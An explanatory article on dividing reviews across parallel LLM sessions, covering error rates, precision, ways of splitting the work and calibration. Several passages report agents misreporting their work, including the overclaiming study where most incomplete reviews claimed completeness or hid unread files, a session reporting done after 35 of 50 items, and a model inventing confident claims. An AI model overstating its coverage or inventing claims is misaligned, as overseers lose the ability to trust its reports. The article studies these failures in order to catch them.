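# Splitting a review across parallel LLM sessions, and telling confident wrong verdicts from right ones

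## What a parallel review is and how its errors are counted

In a parallel review, many runs of a large language model (LLM) examine a large body of material at the same time. Each run reads one part, or its own copy of the whole, and returns a judgement. A program or another model then merges the judgements into one report. Software companies use the method to look for bugs, and AI researchers can use it to read the long logs that AI agents produce. How far a reader can trust the merged report depends on how often the runs report faults that aren't there, how often they miss real ones, and how many faults the material contains.

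### From instruction to merged report

Suppose the owner of a web application wants to know whether any part of it gives out data without checking who is asking, and the code that answers requests is in a folder of twelve files. *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, part of Anthropic's manual for its coding tool Claude Code, includes a sample script for this job. One model run lists the files. The script then starts one run per file to audit that file for missing authentication checks, and collects the results.

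Each of those runs is a *session*, meaning one run of a language model with its own context and no access to what other runs are doing unless someone passes it on. (Anthropic's manuals call the workers "subagents" and keep "session" for the conversation that launches them, but each subagent is a session in this sense.) Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the *context window* as all the text a model can refer to while it produces a response, including the response itself. For the session that audits `orders.ts`, the window contains the instruction, the file, anything else the session has opened and its own output so far. It contains nothing from the other eleven files unless the session opens them.

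The script is the *orchestrator*, the program or model that hands out the work and merges the results. The *fan-out* is the step that hands the files out to many sessions at once. Each file is a *unit*, one item to be judged.

Suppose the session on `orders.ts` reports that line 88 deletes an order without checking that the request comes from a logged-in user. This is a *finding*, a claim that a particular thing is wrong at a particular place. Anthropic's hosted Code Review service posts its findings as comments on the lines concerned. Another session reports that every request in its file goes through a login check. Both reports are *verdicts*. A verdict is any conclusion about a unit or a finding, including the conclusion that nothing is wrong.

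Each verdict has a *transcript*, the record of the session that produced it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses the word for a log of the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and their outputs. The transcript for `orders.ts` would show whether the session ever opened the shared file where the login check might be, a detail that a short merged report usually leaves out.

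The merging step can hide a missing audit. If a session fails or someone stops it, its slot in the results holds an empty value, and the last line of Anthropic's sample script drops empty values. The script then returns eleven audits instead of twelve, and nothing marks the missing file. A reader who sees no finding against that file will probably assume it is sound, even though no session finished reading it. Claude Code's built-in research workflow handles this better by listing claims its checkers could not check as unverified.

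### Why people divide reviews

The simplest reason is volume. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of merged pull requests (proposed code changes, which a colleague normally reads before they are added to the codebase). The company met that target in the tenth month, with the help of AI coding tools. The number of changes per reviewer also doubled, and within months of the order, automated review covered more of the changes than human review did. Much of the remaining human review was approval without comment.

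Agent transcripts accumulate in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute ran nine models ten times each on 71 cybersecurity tasks, producing 6,390 transcripts, many longer than 10,000 words. If half reach that length, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 2,100 hours for that half alone, roughly a working year. The transcripts are worth reading because they can help explain a model's score. In about 30% of one model's transcripts, nearly every message was a refusal to do the task, so its low score partly reflected tasks it had never tried.

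A session's context is also limited. The largest Claude models hold a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and a real codebase can be far larger. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) scanned the Linux kernel's network drivers as a single module of 3.9 million lines. At a rough guess of ten tokens a line, that module would fill the window 39 times. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect known as "context rot". Long sessions also stop early. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) gives the example of a session that handles 35 of the 50 items in a security review and then reports the job as done. Giving each item its own session avoids this, because no session has a list to leave unfinished.

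The last reason to split a review is to save time. Claude Code runs up to 16 of these sessions at once by default, so 480 units that take five minutes each would finish in two and a half hours instead of 40. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, argues that people overrate the time saved and that separate sessions are useful mainly because they keep material out of the orchestrator's context. Garg bases this on one incident and calls it exploratory, but it seems right for reviews, because an orchestrator that had to hold every transcript would run into the same limit that made people divide the work.

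### Two kinds of wrong verdict

A session can report a defect that does not exist (a *false finding*) or clear a unit that has one (a *false "nothing wrong"*).

Li and colleagues document both kinds of error in Claude Code. In the image-processing program ImageMagick, one function reserves memory at line 2770 and, under some conditions, returns at line 2785 without freeing it. The session judged this path safe because the function frees the memory at line 2831, but the program never reaches that line after the early return. Li and colleagues attribute many false findings to a habit of reporting suspicious code before checking that the data could take the dangerous route.

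A false finding wastes time, but someone can check the place it identifies. A false "nothing wrong" gives no place to check, so the error tends to go unnoticed until the defect causes damage or someone reviews the material again.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a deployed AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. This happened mostly because the gate didn't use the notes written by the LLM that judged the conversations. In a corpus of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate failed a conversation only if the ordering agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded check. The review therefore passed all 220. Anyone counting a review's errors has to count them on its final verdicts, rather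 than on the notes from individual sessions.

### A thousand units, twenty of them defective

In an invented example, a review covers 1,000 units, of which 20 are defective. One session judges each unit and either clears it or reports a single finding.

*Sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of real defects that the review reports. At 90% sensitivity, the review reports 18 of the 20 defects and misses 2. *Specificity* is the share of sound units that the review clears. At 95% specificity, the review clears 931 of the 980 sound units and raises false findings on the other 49.

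| | Reported as defective | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective units | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Sound units | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of reported findings that are real. Of the 67 findings in this report, 18 are real, so its precision is 27%.

These sessions are good by most standards, returning the right verdict on 949 of 1,000 units, an error rate of about 5%. But they wrongly flag 5% of the 980 sound units, which is 49, and correctly flag 90% of the 20 defective ones, which is 18, so almost three quarters of their findings are false. When defects are rare, most of a report's findings can be false even if each session has a low error rate.

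The share of correct verdicts is therefore a poor way to grade a review. A program that cleared all 1,000 units without opening any would be right 98% of the time, more often than the sessions above, but would find no problems. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) includes a similar extreme case, a judge that marks every response correct and so produces a perfect score regardless of how many are actually correct.

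People often misread numbers like these, even when their job depends on them. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* uses the example of a blood test that is positive in about 86% of patients with prostate cancer. That 86% is the test's sensitivity, which is easy to mistake for its precision, the probability that a patient who tests positive has cancer. The patient wants to know the precision, but according to *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, studies have repeatedly found that most physicians cannot work it out. The psychologists Gigerenzer and Hoffrage showed in 1995 that counting cases helps. For example, a mammogram might have 90% sensitivity and a 9% false positive rate in a population where 1% of women have breast cancer. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of them test positive. About 89 of the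 990 women without cancer also test positive, so a positive result means cancer about 9% of the time.

*Calibration* is the match between *stated confidence* (how sure a session says or sounds that it is, in words or as a number) and the share of verdicts that prove right. Suppose each of the 67 findings is marked "90% sure". If that confidence were well calibrated, about 60 of them would be real, but only 18 are. A session could be this overconfident because it sees only one unit and can't tell from it that 980 of the thousand are fine. Work on LLM judges also uses "calibration" to mean fitting a judge's error rates to a set of human-labelled items, which doesn't involve how confident the judge sounds.

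### What changes when half the units are defective

If the same sessions review 1,000 units of which 500 are defective, they still catch 90% of the defects, reporting 450 and missing 50. They also still clear 95% of the sound units, which is 475, and raise false findings on the other 25. Precision is now 450 out of 475, or about 95%.

In general, if *p* is the share of units that are defective (the *base rate*), *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, then

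$$\text{precision}=\frac{p\,s}{p\,s+(1-p)(1-c)}$$

This calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. With 20 defective units and 980 sound ones, the odds that a unit is defective start at 1 to 49. A finding multiplies those odds by *s*/(1 − *c*), here 0.90/0.05 = 18, which gives 18 real findings for every 49 false ones. If the odds start even, the same factor gives 18 real findings for every false one. For these sessions, half the findings are real when about 53 units in 1,000 are defective.

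Clearances become less reliable as defects become more common. In the original example, only 2 of the 933 cleared units are defective, so a "nothing wrong" verdict is almost always right, though mainly because nearly all the units were sound to begin with. When half the units are defective, 50 of the 525 cleared units have a missed defect, or nearly one in ten.

If defects are rare, improving specificity helps more than improving sensitivity. Perfect sensitivity in the original example would add 2 real findings and raise precision from 27% to 29%. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% would cut the false findings from 49 to about 10 and raise precision to 65%. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a more extreme case at the image-sharing company Pinterest, where an LLM labels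 samples of posts every day. If one post in a thousand breaks a rule, and the LLM wrongly flags one harmless post in a thousand, about half of the posts it flags are harmless. So they tune their prompts for few false positives first, and treat recall as a constraint. They add that most false positives in their field are borderline under the written policy rather than clearly harmless.

The arithmetic assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay constant when the base rate changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them as stable for practical purposes, but says they can shift somewhat with the population. The assumption is less safe for LLM sessions, because both numbers depend on the instructions and the kind of defect. When Li and colleagues gave two coding agents a list of the functions that reserve and free memory in each project, the share of known memory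 leaks found rose from 68% to 90% for OpenAI's Codex and from 80% to 96% for Claude Code.

Measured precision varies widely in real reviews. On C/C++ code with known vulnerabilities, the same two agents averaged 60% recall and 32% precision, although some of the "false" findings could be real bugs that nobody had catalogued. Li and colleagues then ran both agents on current open-source projects. In C/C++ code, 2 of Codex's 22 findings were false, compared with 40 of Claude Code's 54. In Java, 7 of Codex's 22 were false, compared with 63 of Claude Code's 77. Both agents read the same code, so the base rate cannot explain the gap. The comparison is limited because Codex labelled the findings, including its own, although people checked 621 of the labels and found 94% of them accurate. The counts are also small, and both agents ran on models that have since been followed by newer ones.

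Scientific papers look more like the half-defective case. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of Nature-family papers with 45 expert scientists, 81.8% of the criticisms that only AI reviewers raised were correct. This is probably because nearly every manuscript has something to criticise, while most lines of code contain no vulnerability. The comparison is loose, though, because a criticism can be correct but minor, whereas a vulnerability report is correct only if the code has a real security flaw.

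## Dividing the work between sessions

How much a review finds depends partly on how the orchestrator divides the work. The orchestrator can give each session a share of the units, give each session one class of fault to look for, or give several sessions the same task. Large reviews usually combine these methods.

### By part

In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to give each session its own share of the code. They took 20 open-source repositories as they stood at the start of 2025 and listed 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Coding agents asked to audit a whole repository reported only a handful of findings and recovered under 1% of those bugs. When Paina and colleagues split each repository into small groups of files and started a separate session for each group, recall rose roughly tenfold.

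A program scored every file by its size, number of functions and links to other files. It gave each of the most complex files its own session and grouped the rest by directory, up to 60,000 tokens a group. That made 740 sessions for 4,468 files. Every session also received a shared description of the project and an extract from its call graph (a map of which functions call which), and could open any other file. Even so, the best configuration recovered only 20.8% of the bugs.

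Engineers at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had a similar experience with their own code. They guess in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that one session can usefully cover perhaps 0.1% of a 100,000-line repository before its context fills up.

When a review is divided by part, each session can't see anything outside its share. *OpenCodeReview* (2026), which describes a tool that gives each file of a code change to its own subagent, calls this a trade-off between coherent context and efficiency. Dividing by part works best when a session can judge most units without seeing the others, as with transcripts of separate tasks or unrelated papers.

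### By concern

Several sessions can also read the same material with different instructions, such as one for security and one for performance. Each session then needs shorter instructions and can have its own tools, model and list of things to ignore. Cloudflare noticed that its bug-hunting sessions drifted towards the kinds of attack that had already produced findings, and giving sessions different instructions also counters this.

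The measured gains from splitting a review are small so far. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) compared Hydra Reviewer, a tool in which 18 agents each cover one aspect of code quality, with a single session given all 18 sets of instructions in one prompt. On 328 Java code changes, an LLM judge rated 48.6% of Hydra Reviewer's comments fully accurate, against 55.8% of the single session's, and Hydra Reviewer used about 29 times as many tokens. In another pair of systems, built around code-analysis tools, the split version's comments were more often fully accurate (74.9% against 63.6%), but a fifth of them asked for no code change, against 2% of the single session's.

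This evidence isn't strong. All four systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, and Li, Dam and Ahmed did not count missed defects, which a split is supposed to reduce. A single code change also fits easily into one session.

When a review is divided by concern, no session looks for faults outside the listed concerns. For example, in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), which tests Claude Code on a benchmark from the security company Snyk, Claude Opus 5 missed 14 of the 46 vulnerabilities that lay within a single file. Of those 14, 8 belonged to classes that Claude Code's review policy excludes or restricts. Splitting by concern is probably worth the tokens when the concerns need different tools or exclusions, or when one session could not follow all the instructions at once.

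### By repetition

Giving several sessions the same task guards against one session overlooking something. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, planted nine defects in each of 47 software design documents. A single session found 50.4% of them on average, and three sessions with the same instructions found 54.4% between them. A Google plugin that runs five different review stages and merges their reports found 44.9% and took five times as long as the single session. These figures look low because a third of the defects contradicted a conversation that none of these reviewers had seen. Excluding those defects, the single session found about 75%, the three sessions about 81%, and the plugin about 67%.

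The plugin lost some recall in the merge. When Farrag counted the stage reports together with the final one, recall rose to 52.0%, although a longer list also gives the LLM judges more chances to credit a match by accident.

Repeats help only with defects that a session sometimes catches. In 141 cases, the planted defect was a decision missing from the document. All three sessions found 79 of these omissions, and none found 43. More repeats would probably not have found many of the 43, because sessions of one model tend to miss the same things. Sessions that could read the missing conversation caught these omissions 85% of the time, so the others lacked information.

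Repetition seems to matter more in open-ended bug hunts. Jones, Godoi and Bourzikas describe a later version of Cloudflare's system in *Build your own vulnerability harness*, and report that one run finds only about half the bugs that several runs find together. Repetition also produces more findings to read. Farrag's three sessions produced about 69 per document before duplicates were removed, compared with 23 for one session. Repetition is therefore a good choice only for the units where a missed problem would do the most harm.

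Cloudflare's bug hunt uses all these divisions. Each task pairs one class of attack with one area of the code. About fifty tasks run at once, and areas with thin coverage go back in the queue.

### Faults that span two parts

Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly code, once had a bug in which one caller passed a different kind of table index than the runtime expected. To catch it, a reviewer needed some information from outside the changed code. A session that was given only the caller or only the runtime could reasonably have approved its part.

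*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 265 real code changes, nearly all of which had introduced a vulnerability. Recall was 69.6% for flaws with a root cause in one file and 38.5% for flaws spread over five or more. The agents could open the whole repository, so splitting the work didn't cause the drop, but a session that can't open the other files would presumably do worse.

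On Snyk's benchmark, Claude Opus 5 matched 53 of 62 vulnerabilities that crossed files, a higher rate than for those inside one file. The difficult group was cross-site scripting (an attacker's code running in someone else's browser) across files, where no tool matched more than 4 of 7. In 5 of those 7, data passed from server code to a browser page. Seven cases are very few, but sessions seem able to follow code between files when they have access to both, and seem to struggle more at the border between two systems. Cloudflare also lists this border as a weakness of its code review, whose sessions can flag a changed interface but can't check that every program using it has changed too.

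In a merged report, this failure looks like two clearances that depend on each other. The session on the caller assumes that the function checks its input, and the session on the function assumes that the caller already has. A reader can notice this only if the sessions write down their assumptions. The orchestrator can then give both parts to one more session. Cloudflare does something similar for shared libraries. After confirming a bug in one, it starts a session in each repository that uses the library to check whether an attacker's input can reach the bug from there.

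### Different standards

Two sessions can read the same unit equally well and still disagree about what counts as a defect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared essay scores from 11 LLM judges with human scores. Individual judges were off by 23 to 189 points on a 1,000-point scale, and they differed from each other by up to 219 points. Switching between a rubric with separate criteria and one with a single overall score moved some judges' scores by more than half a standard deviation of the human scores, so a correction for one set of instructions may not work for another.

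Essay marks are very different from bug reports, and sessions that share a model and instructions should differ less than 11 different judges. But an orchestrator can change models without the reader knowing. Cloudflare's code-review system switches to an older model from the same family when one is overloaded.

A session that reports far more or far fewer defects than the others may be judging its units differently. But if the orchestrator assigned units by directory, the difference may be real, since some directories have more defects than others. If it shuffled the units first, a large gap probably comes from the session. Giving every session a few of the same units makes differences in judgment easier to see.

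### Missing and outdated inputs

Farrag's experiment also shows how much a review can lose when the orchestrator leaves out context. Each design document came with a scripted conversation in which a developer and a model had agreed on the design. In one, the developer asked for pending commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the document said five minutes. Only some reviewers received the conversation.

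| Share of planted defects found | Decision missing from the document | Document contradicts the agreement | Error visible in the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session, with the conversation | 94.8% | 98.3% | 87.5% |
| One session, document only | 62.4% | 0.2% | 88.4% |
| Five-stage plugin, document only | 53.9% | 1.4% | 79.4% |

The 0.2% is by design, because Farrag kept only contradictions that a reader could not spot from the document alone. The last column matters more to someone reading a report, because it shows that a session without the conversation found visible errors just as well, so its report would have looked equally competent. A reader cannot tell from a verdict that an input was missing, so the only protection is a list of what each session received.

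Outdated inputs are easier to spot, because findings cite lines that no longer exist. In Anthropic's Code Review, this happens when a developer adds code during a review, and the service lists such findings under a separate heading. Project notes also go out of date. Cloudflare runs one reviewer just to check the instruction files that AI agents read, because an agent with outdated instructions will keep writing tests for a framework the team has dropped. Recording the version of every file a session read would make both problems traceable.

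### Partial reading, and how to record coverage

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files that fitted comfortably in their context windows. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have done a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

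Runs that wrongly claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for runs that opened every file. Smyth and colleagues developed the scenarios partly by looking for ones that produced this behaviour, so the rates will be too high for easier jobs.

Dividing the work helps models cover all the files, but they still rarely disclose it when they miss some. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate to subagents, more runs covered every file. Of the reviews that were still incomplete, 83% to 100%, depending on the model, didn't disclose that they were incomplete.

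The final report is therefore a poor source for what a session read. A program can compare the tool outputs in the transcript with the list of assigned files. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if a tool output contained at least one line that occurs in no other file. This rule is generous, since 17.8% of the runs that touched every file had read less than half the lines. A coverage record should therefore list lines as well as files. Even then, it can't show that the session thought about what it read. When all the evidence for a planted defect had appeared in the session's context, the session reported the defect only 83% of the time.

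Cloudflare's bug hunt keeps a coarser record, a grid of code areas by attack classes. An agent creates new tasks for cells with little coverage until they stop producing findings. The system also treats a session that reports nothing as "shallow" and runs it again. Jones and colleagues learned to distrust clean results after errors from the model provider sometimes arrived as ordinary text, which the orchestrator recorded as a finished task with no findings.

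### Forms with no room for "sound" or "could not tell"

If the output form asks only for a list of bugs, an empty list can mean that the code is sound, that the session never read it, or that the session read it and could not decide.

Such a form also encourages false findings. In Cloudflare's experience, models asked to find bugs will report them "whether the code has any or not", mostly hedged with words like "potentially". An unsure session has to either report a weak finding or report nothing, and both are misleading.

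The signs are a report with no undecided units and many findings worded "could in theory". Cloudflare's bug hunt gives sessions two ways to record doubt. Findings that look plausible but need a person to reproduce them get their own category. Sessions can also add what they lack, such as a particular operating system to test on, to a "wishlist", and the system reruns the task once a person supplies it. Across 128 repositories, sessions used the wishlist 25,472 times, more than any other tool. A plain list of bugs would have had no place for most of those requests.

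### Anthropic's Code Review

Anthropic launched Code Review in March 2026 for teams that use Claude Code. It divides by concern:

1. When a developer opens a pull request, the service starts several sessions at once, more of them for larger or more complex changes.
2. Each session reads the change and the code around it, and looks for a different class of problem.
3. A verification step checks each candidate finding against how the code actually behaves, and drops those that fail.
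4. The service removes duplicates and ranks the rest by severity.
5. It posts each finding as a comment on the line concerned, with a summary at the top.

A review takes about 20 minutes on average, and a person still decides whether to accept the change. Teams can add a file of their own rules, which both the finding and the verifying sessions receive. Anthropic's manual doesn't list the classes of problem that the sessions divide between them, so a customer can't tell which faults no session looks for. A researcher quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* complained about the missing list at the launch.

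According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, 16% of the company's own pull requests got substantive review comments before it used Code Review, and 54% did afterwards. Code Review reported findings on 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with 7.5 issues on average, and on 31% of those with fewer than 50. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect.

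That last figure doesn't mean that precision is above 99%, because it counts only the findings that engineers marked as wrong. If the service posts 1,000 findings, and engineers look closely at 100 and mark 9 as wrong, the figure is 0.9%, although 9% of the checked findings were wrong. The count leaves out bad comments that engineers ignore, or accept and respond to with a pointless change. The public version has a thumbs-down button for findings that are "wrong or noisy", which mixes two different complaints. Engineers also can't mark a bug that the review missed, so the figure doesn't measure sensitivity. The rise from 16% to 54% shows that people get more comments, which is probably good, but not how many more bugs they catch.

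### Cloudflare's coordinator

Cloudflare's system for everyday code changes, described in Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), also divides by concern, but puts a model in charge of the merge:

1. A program removes files that people rarely review by hand, such as lists of dependencies and most generated code.
2. It sorts the change into a risk tier. A change of up to ten lines gets one general reviewer. A change of more than 100 lines, or one that touches security-related files, gets the full set.
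3. A coordinating session starts up to seven reviewers, for concerns such as security, performance and documentation. Each has instructions on what to flag and what not to flag.
4. The reviewers return findings marked critical, warning or suggestion. The program stops any reviewer that takes longer than five minutes, or ten for code quality.
5. The coordinator removes duplicates and drops findings it considers speculative or wrong, opening the source code when it isn't sure.
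6. It approves the change or blocks it, following a written rubric that leans towards approval.

Between March 10 and April 9, 2026, Cloudflare's system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 proposed changes. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds, and the average cost was $1.19. The system reported 159,103 findings, or about 1.2 per review, a rate Cloudflare says is low on purpose. Engineers forced an approval for 0.6% of changes.

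None of this measures how many findings were right. The low rate of forced approvals is partly a result of the rubric, since engineers have little reason to override a system that rarely blocks them. Cloudflare writes that the security reviewer had the highest proportion of critical findings, at 4%, but its table lists 6,460 critical findings out of 74,898 for the code quality reviewer, or nearly 9%. Code quality problems may be more serious at Cloudflare, or the two reviewers may apply "critical" differently, and the counts aren't enough to tell which.

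The coordinator's filter calls for the same caution, because it will remove some real findings along with the false ones, as the merge in Farrag's experiment seems to have done. Anyone who runs a design like this should keep the dropped findings and check a sample of them.

### Letting sessions talk

Unlike the sessions described so far, the agents in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) could see one another's results. Researchers started 45 agents, each with its own virtual machine and the same instructions to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's reports, and a separate agent decided whether each reported vulnerability was real and new. For comparison, the researchers had independent agents search assigned sections of each project's core code.

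With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The group therefore found about three times as many per token. But roughly half of its vulnerabilities were outside the core directories, where the independent agents had not been told to look. Anthropic judges the two methods comparable per token when only the core code is counted.

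The agents in the group could choose where to look as well as talk, so the experiment can't show that talking made them better at finding bugs. The freedom to choose may explain most of the difference. Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets, so the group missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found, even with four times the tokens. Running both setups is worthwhile if the budget allows.

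Other experiments by Anthropic suggest that discussion is riskier when agents have to agree on a judgement. In one, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all shared pointed to the wrong option, and the facts that pointed to the right one were split among individual agents. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. A reviewer who is the only one to have seen the decisive file is in much the same position as an agent holding facts the others lack. It seems sensible to let sessions share where they have looked and what tools they have built, but to keep verdicts private until each session has written its own.

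### What to put in each session's instructions

For the `orders.ts` audit from the previous section, the instructions might read:

> Check every request handler in `orders.ts` for data access without a login check. Open any other file you need. Report a defect only if you can give the line, a request that reaches it and the missing check. Mark each handler "defect", "sound" or "could not tell". If "sound" depends on code you have not read, name that code. If you could not tell, say what you would need to decide. List the files and lines you read.

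The scope is narrow because broad requests make sessions wander. Cloudflare got better results when it named one kind of attack and one function, described the system, and noted what earlier sessions had covered.

The criteria specify what evidence a finding needs. Anthropic suggests requiring a file and line for any claim about behaviour, so that a session can't infer what a function does from its name. Cloudflare's bug-hunting sessions must identify the attacker and the boundary the attack crosses before filing a finding, which removes findings such as "someone with write access to the database can write to it". Cloudflare also found that telling reviewers what to ignore was the most valuable part of the prompt. Whoever merges the results should keep track of what reviewers were told to ignore, because a clearance does not cover it.

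The session's list of files and lines is useful mainly as something to check. Smyth and colleagues asked their agents to describe the scope of their reviews, but most of the incomplete reviews still misled the reader. A program should build the coverage record from the tool outputs, compare it with the session's list, and send back any unit where the two disagree.

Allowing sessions to abstain can also lower recall. When Yang and colleagues ran a model through OpenAI's security-review plugin, recall was 8.3 points lower than with the same model in OpenAI's ordinary coding tool, mostly because the plugin abstained more often. If the merged report records an abstention as "could not tell", a person or another session can take up that unit, whereas an empty list would wrongly suggest that the session had cleared it.

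## Why a wrong verdict sounds as sure as a right one

In the 1,000-unit example, 18 of the 67 findings are real and 49 are false. A reader who can't check all 67 will probably start with the ones that sound most certain. Suppose 90% of the real findings and 85% of the false ones are worded confidently. The confident group then contains about 16 real findings and 42 false ones. Checking only that group raises precision from 27% to 28%, but leaves out nine findings, about two of them real.

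Confidence helps identify real findings only if the sessions sound sure about real and false findings at different rates. Here they sound sure about 90% of the real ones and 85% of the false ones, so confidence multiplies the odds that a finding is real by 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. Half of the confident findings would be real if the sessions still sounded sure about 90% of the real ones but only a third of the false ones.

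### Checked and unchecked claims come out the same way

A language model writes its report one token at a time, and nothing in that process makes the wording depend on whether the session checked the claim. The sentence "no caller passes an empty value here" can come from a session that opened every caller or from one that guessed from the function's name.

Generating text one word at a time partly explains why a model's wrong verdicts sound sure, but it can't be the whole explanation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also produce one word at a time. Training could teach a model to hedge claims it hasn't checked, and some models do this to a degree.

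Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, describes using Claude Fable 5 to help write up an experiment. The model gave accurate tables from the result files and three unhedged, unsupported claims about the study's design. One claim was that the study had no test of questions that need many linked look-ups, although such a test was its main instrument. Sánchez saw no obvious difference in tone between the tables and the invented claims, and found the errors by checking the source documents. This single incident shows only that true and invented claims can appear together in the same tone.

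### The scoring argument

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation is partly statistical. A model can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a birthday that appears only once in the training text is hard to get right. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the researchers expect a model that has only learned to predict text to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

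This explains why models make errors, but a model could still say "I don't know". The rest of the explanation concerns grading. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model that has probability *p* of being right expects to score

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

by answering. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) turns this into *p* − *t*, so answering beats abstaining exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3 points the threshold is 75%, and with 9 points it is 90%. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

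If wrong answers carry no penalty, *t* is 0, and any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Most tests of language models work this way. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. Developers choose between models and training methods partly by these scores, so they may end up selecting for guessing.

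Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the argument. On a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

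The algebra is certain, but the claim that benchmark grading made today's models overconfident is a plausible conjecture. The experiment in the *Nature* version changed the instructions given to four already trained models, not their training. When told what an abstention was worth, the models abstained more as its value rose. But at the settings equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four would have scored higher by never answering. Stating the penalty for an error therefore helps, but a model that overestimates its chance of being right will still answer too often.

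A review can use the same calculation, with separate penalties for the two kinds of wrong verdict. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a false finding loses 1 and a false "nothing wrong" loses 9. A session should then report a defect when it is more than 50% likely to be real, and clear the unit only when that likelihood is below 10%. Between those thresholds, it should answer "could not tell".

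### Post-training can weaken calibration

Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. The best-known evidence that this second stage can damage calibration is a chart OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave to the options in multiple-choice questions matched how often those options were right, but afterwards they matched much less well.

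GPT-4 is now several generations old, and more recent results are mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining. In its own tests, though, GPT-5 was better calibrated at standard and high reasoning effort than at low, and within each family, larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. More training has made stated confidence less reliable in particular models, but this isn't a general rule.

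### Merging and ranking

The other two mechanisms belong to the orchestrator, and both are conjectures that nobody seems to have measured directly.

Merging findings can remove their hedges. A session might write, "Line 88 of `orders.ts` deletes an order without a login check, unless the router adds one. I did not open the router." An orchestrator that has to fit 67 findings on a page may shorten this to "line 88 deletes orders without a login check". This cuts the most useful part, which showed which file would settle the question. The quality gate that Zhang and colleagues studied lost its judge's suspicions in a related way.

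Ranking by severity could push false findings to the top. A session that misreads a harmless function as open to anyone on the internet will label it critical, while a session that correctly describes a small bug will label it minor. In an invented example, if 15 of the 49 false findings and 3 of the 18 real ones are labeled critical, precision is 17% among the critical findings, compared with 27% overall. Ranking by severity could instead push real findings to the top if serious bugs leave clearer evidence. Anyone who has checked a sample of findings can find out which happens by calculating precision at each severity level.

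### Three signals that people call confidence

Besides how sure the judge says it is, "confidence" can refer to *token probabilities*, the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. If a judge has to answer A or B, the probability it gives to the token "A" is a kind of confidence, however sure it then claims to be. The third signal is *agreement across reruns*, which is how often fresh sessions return the same verdict.

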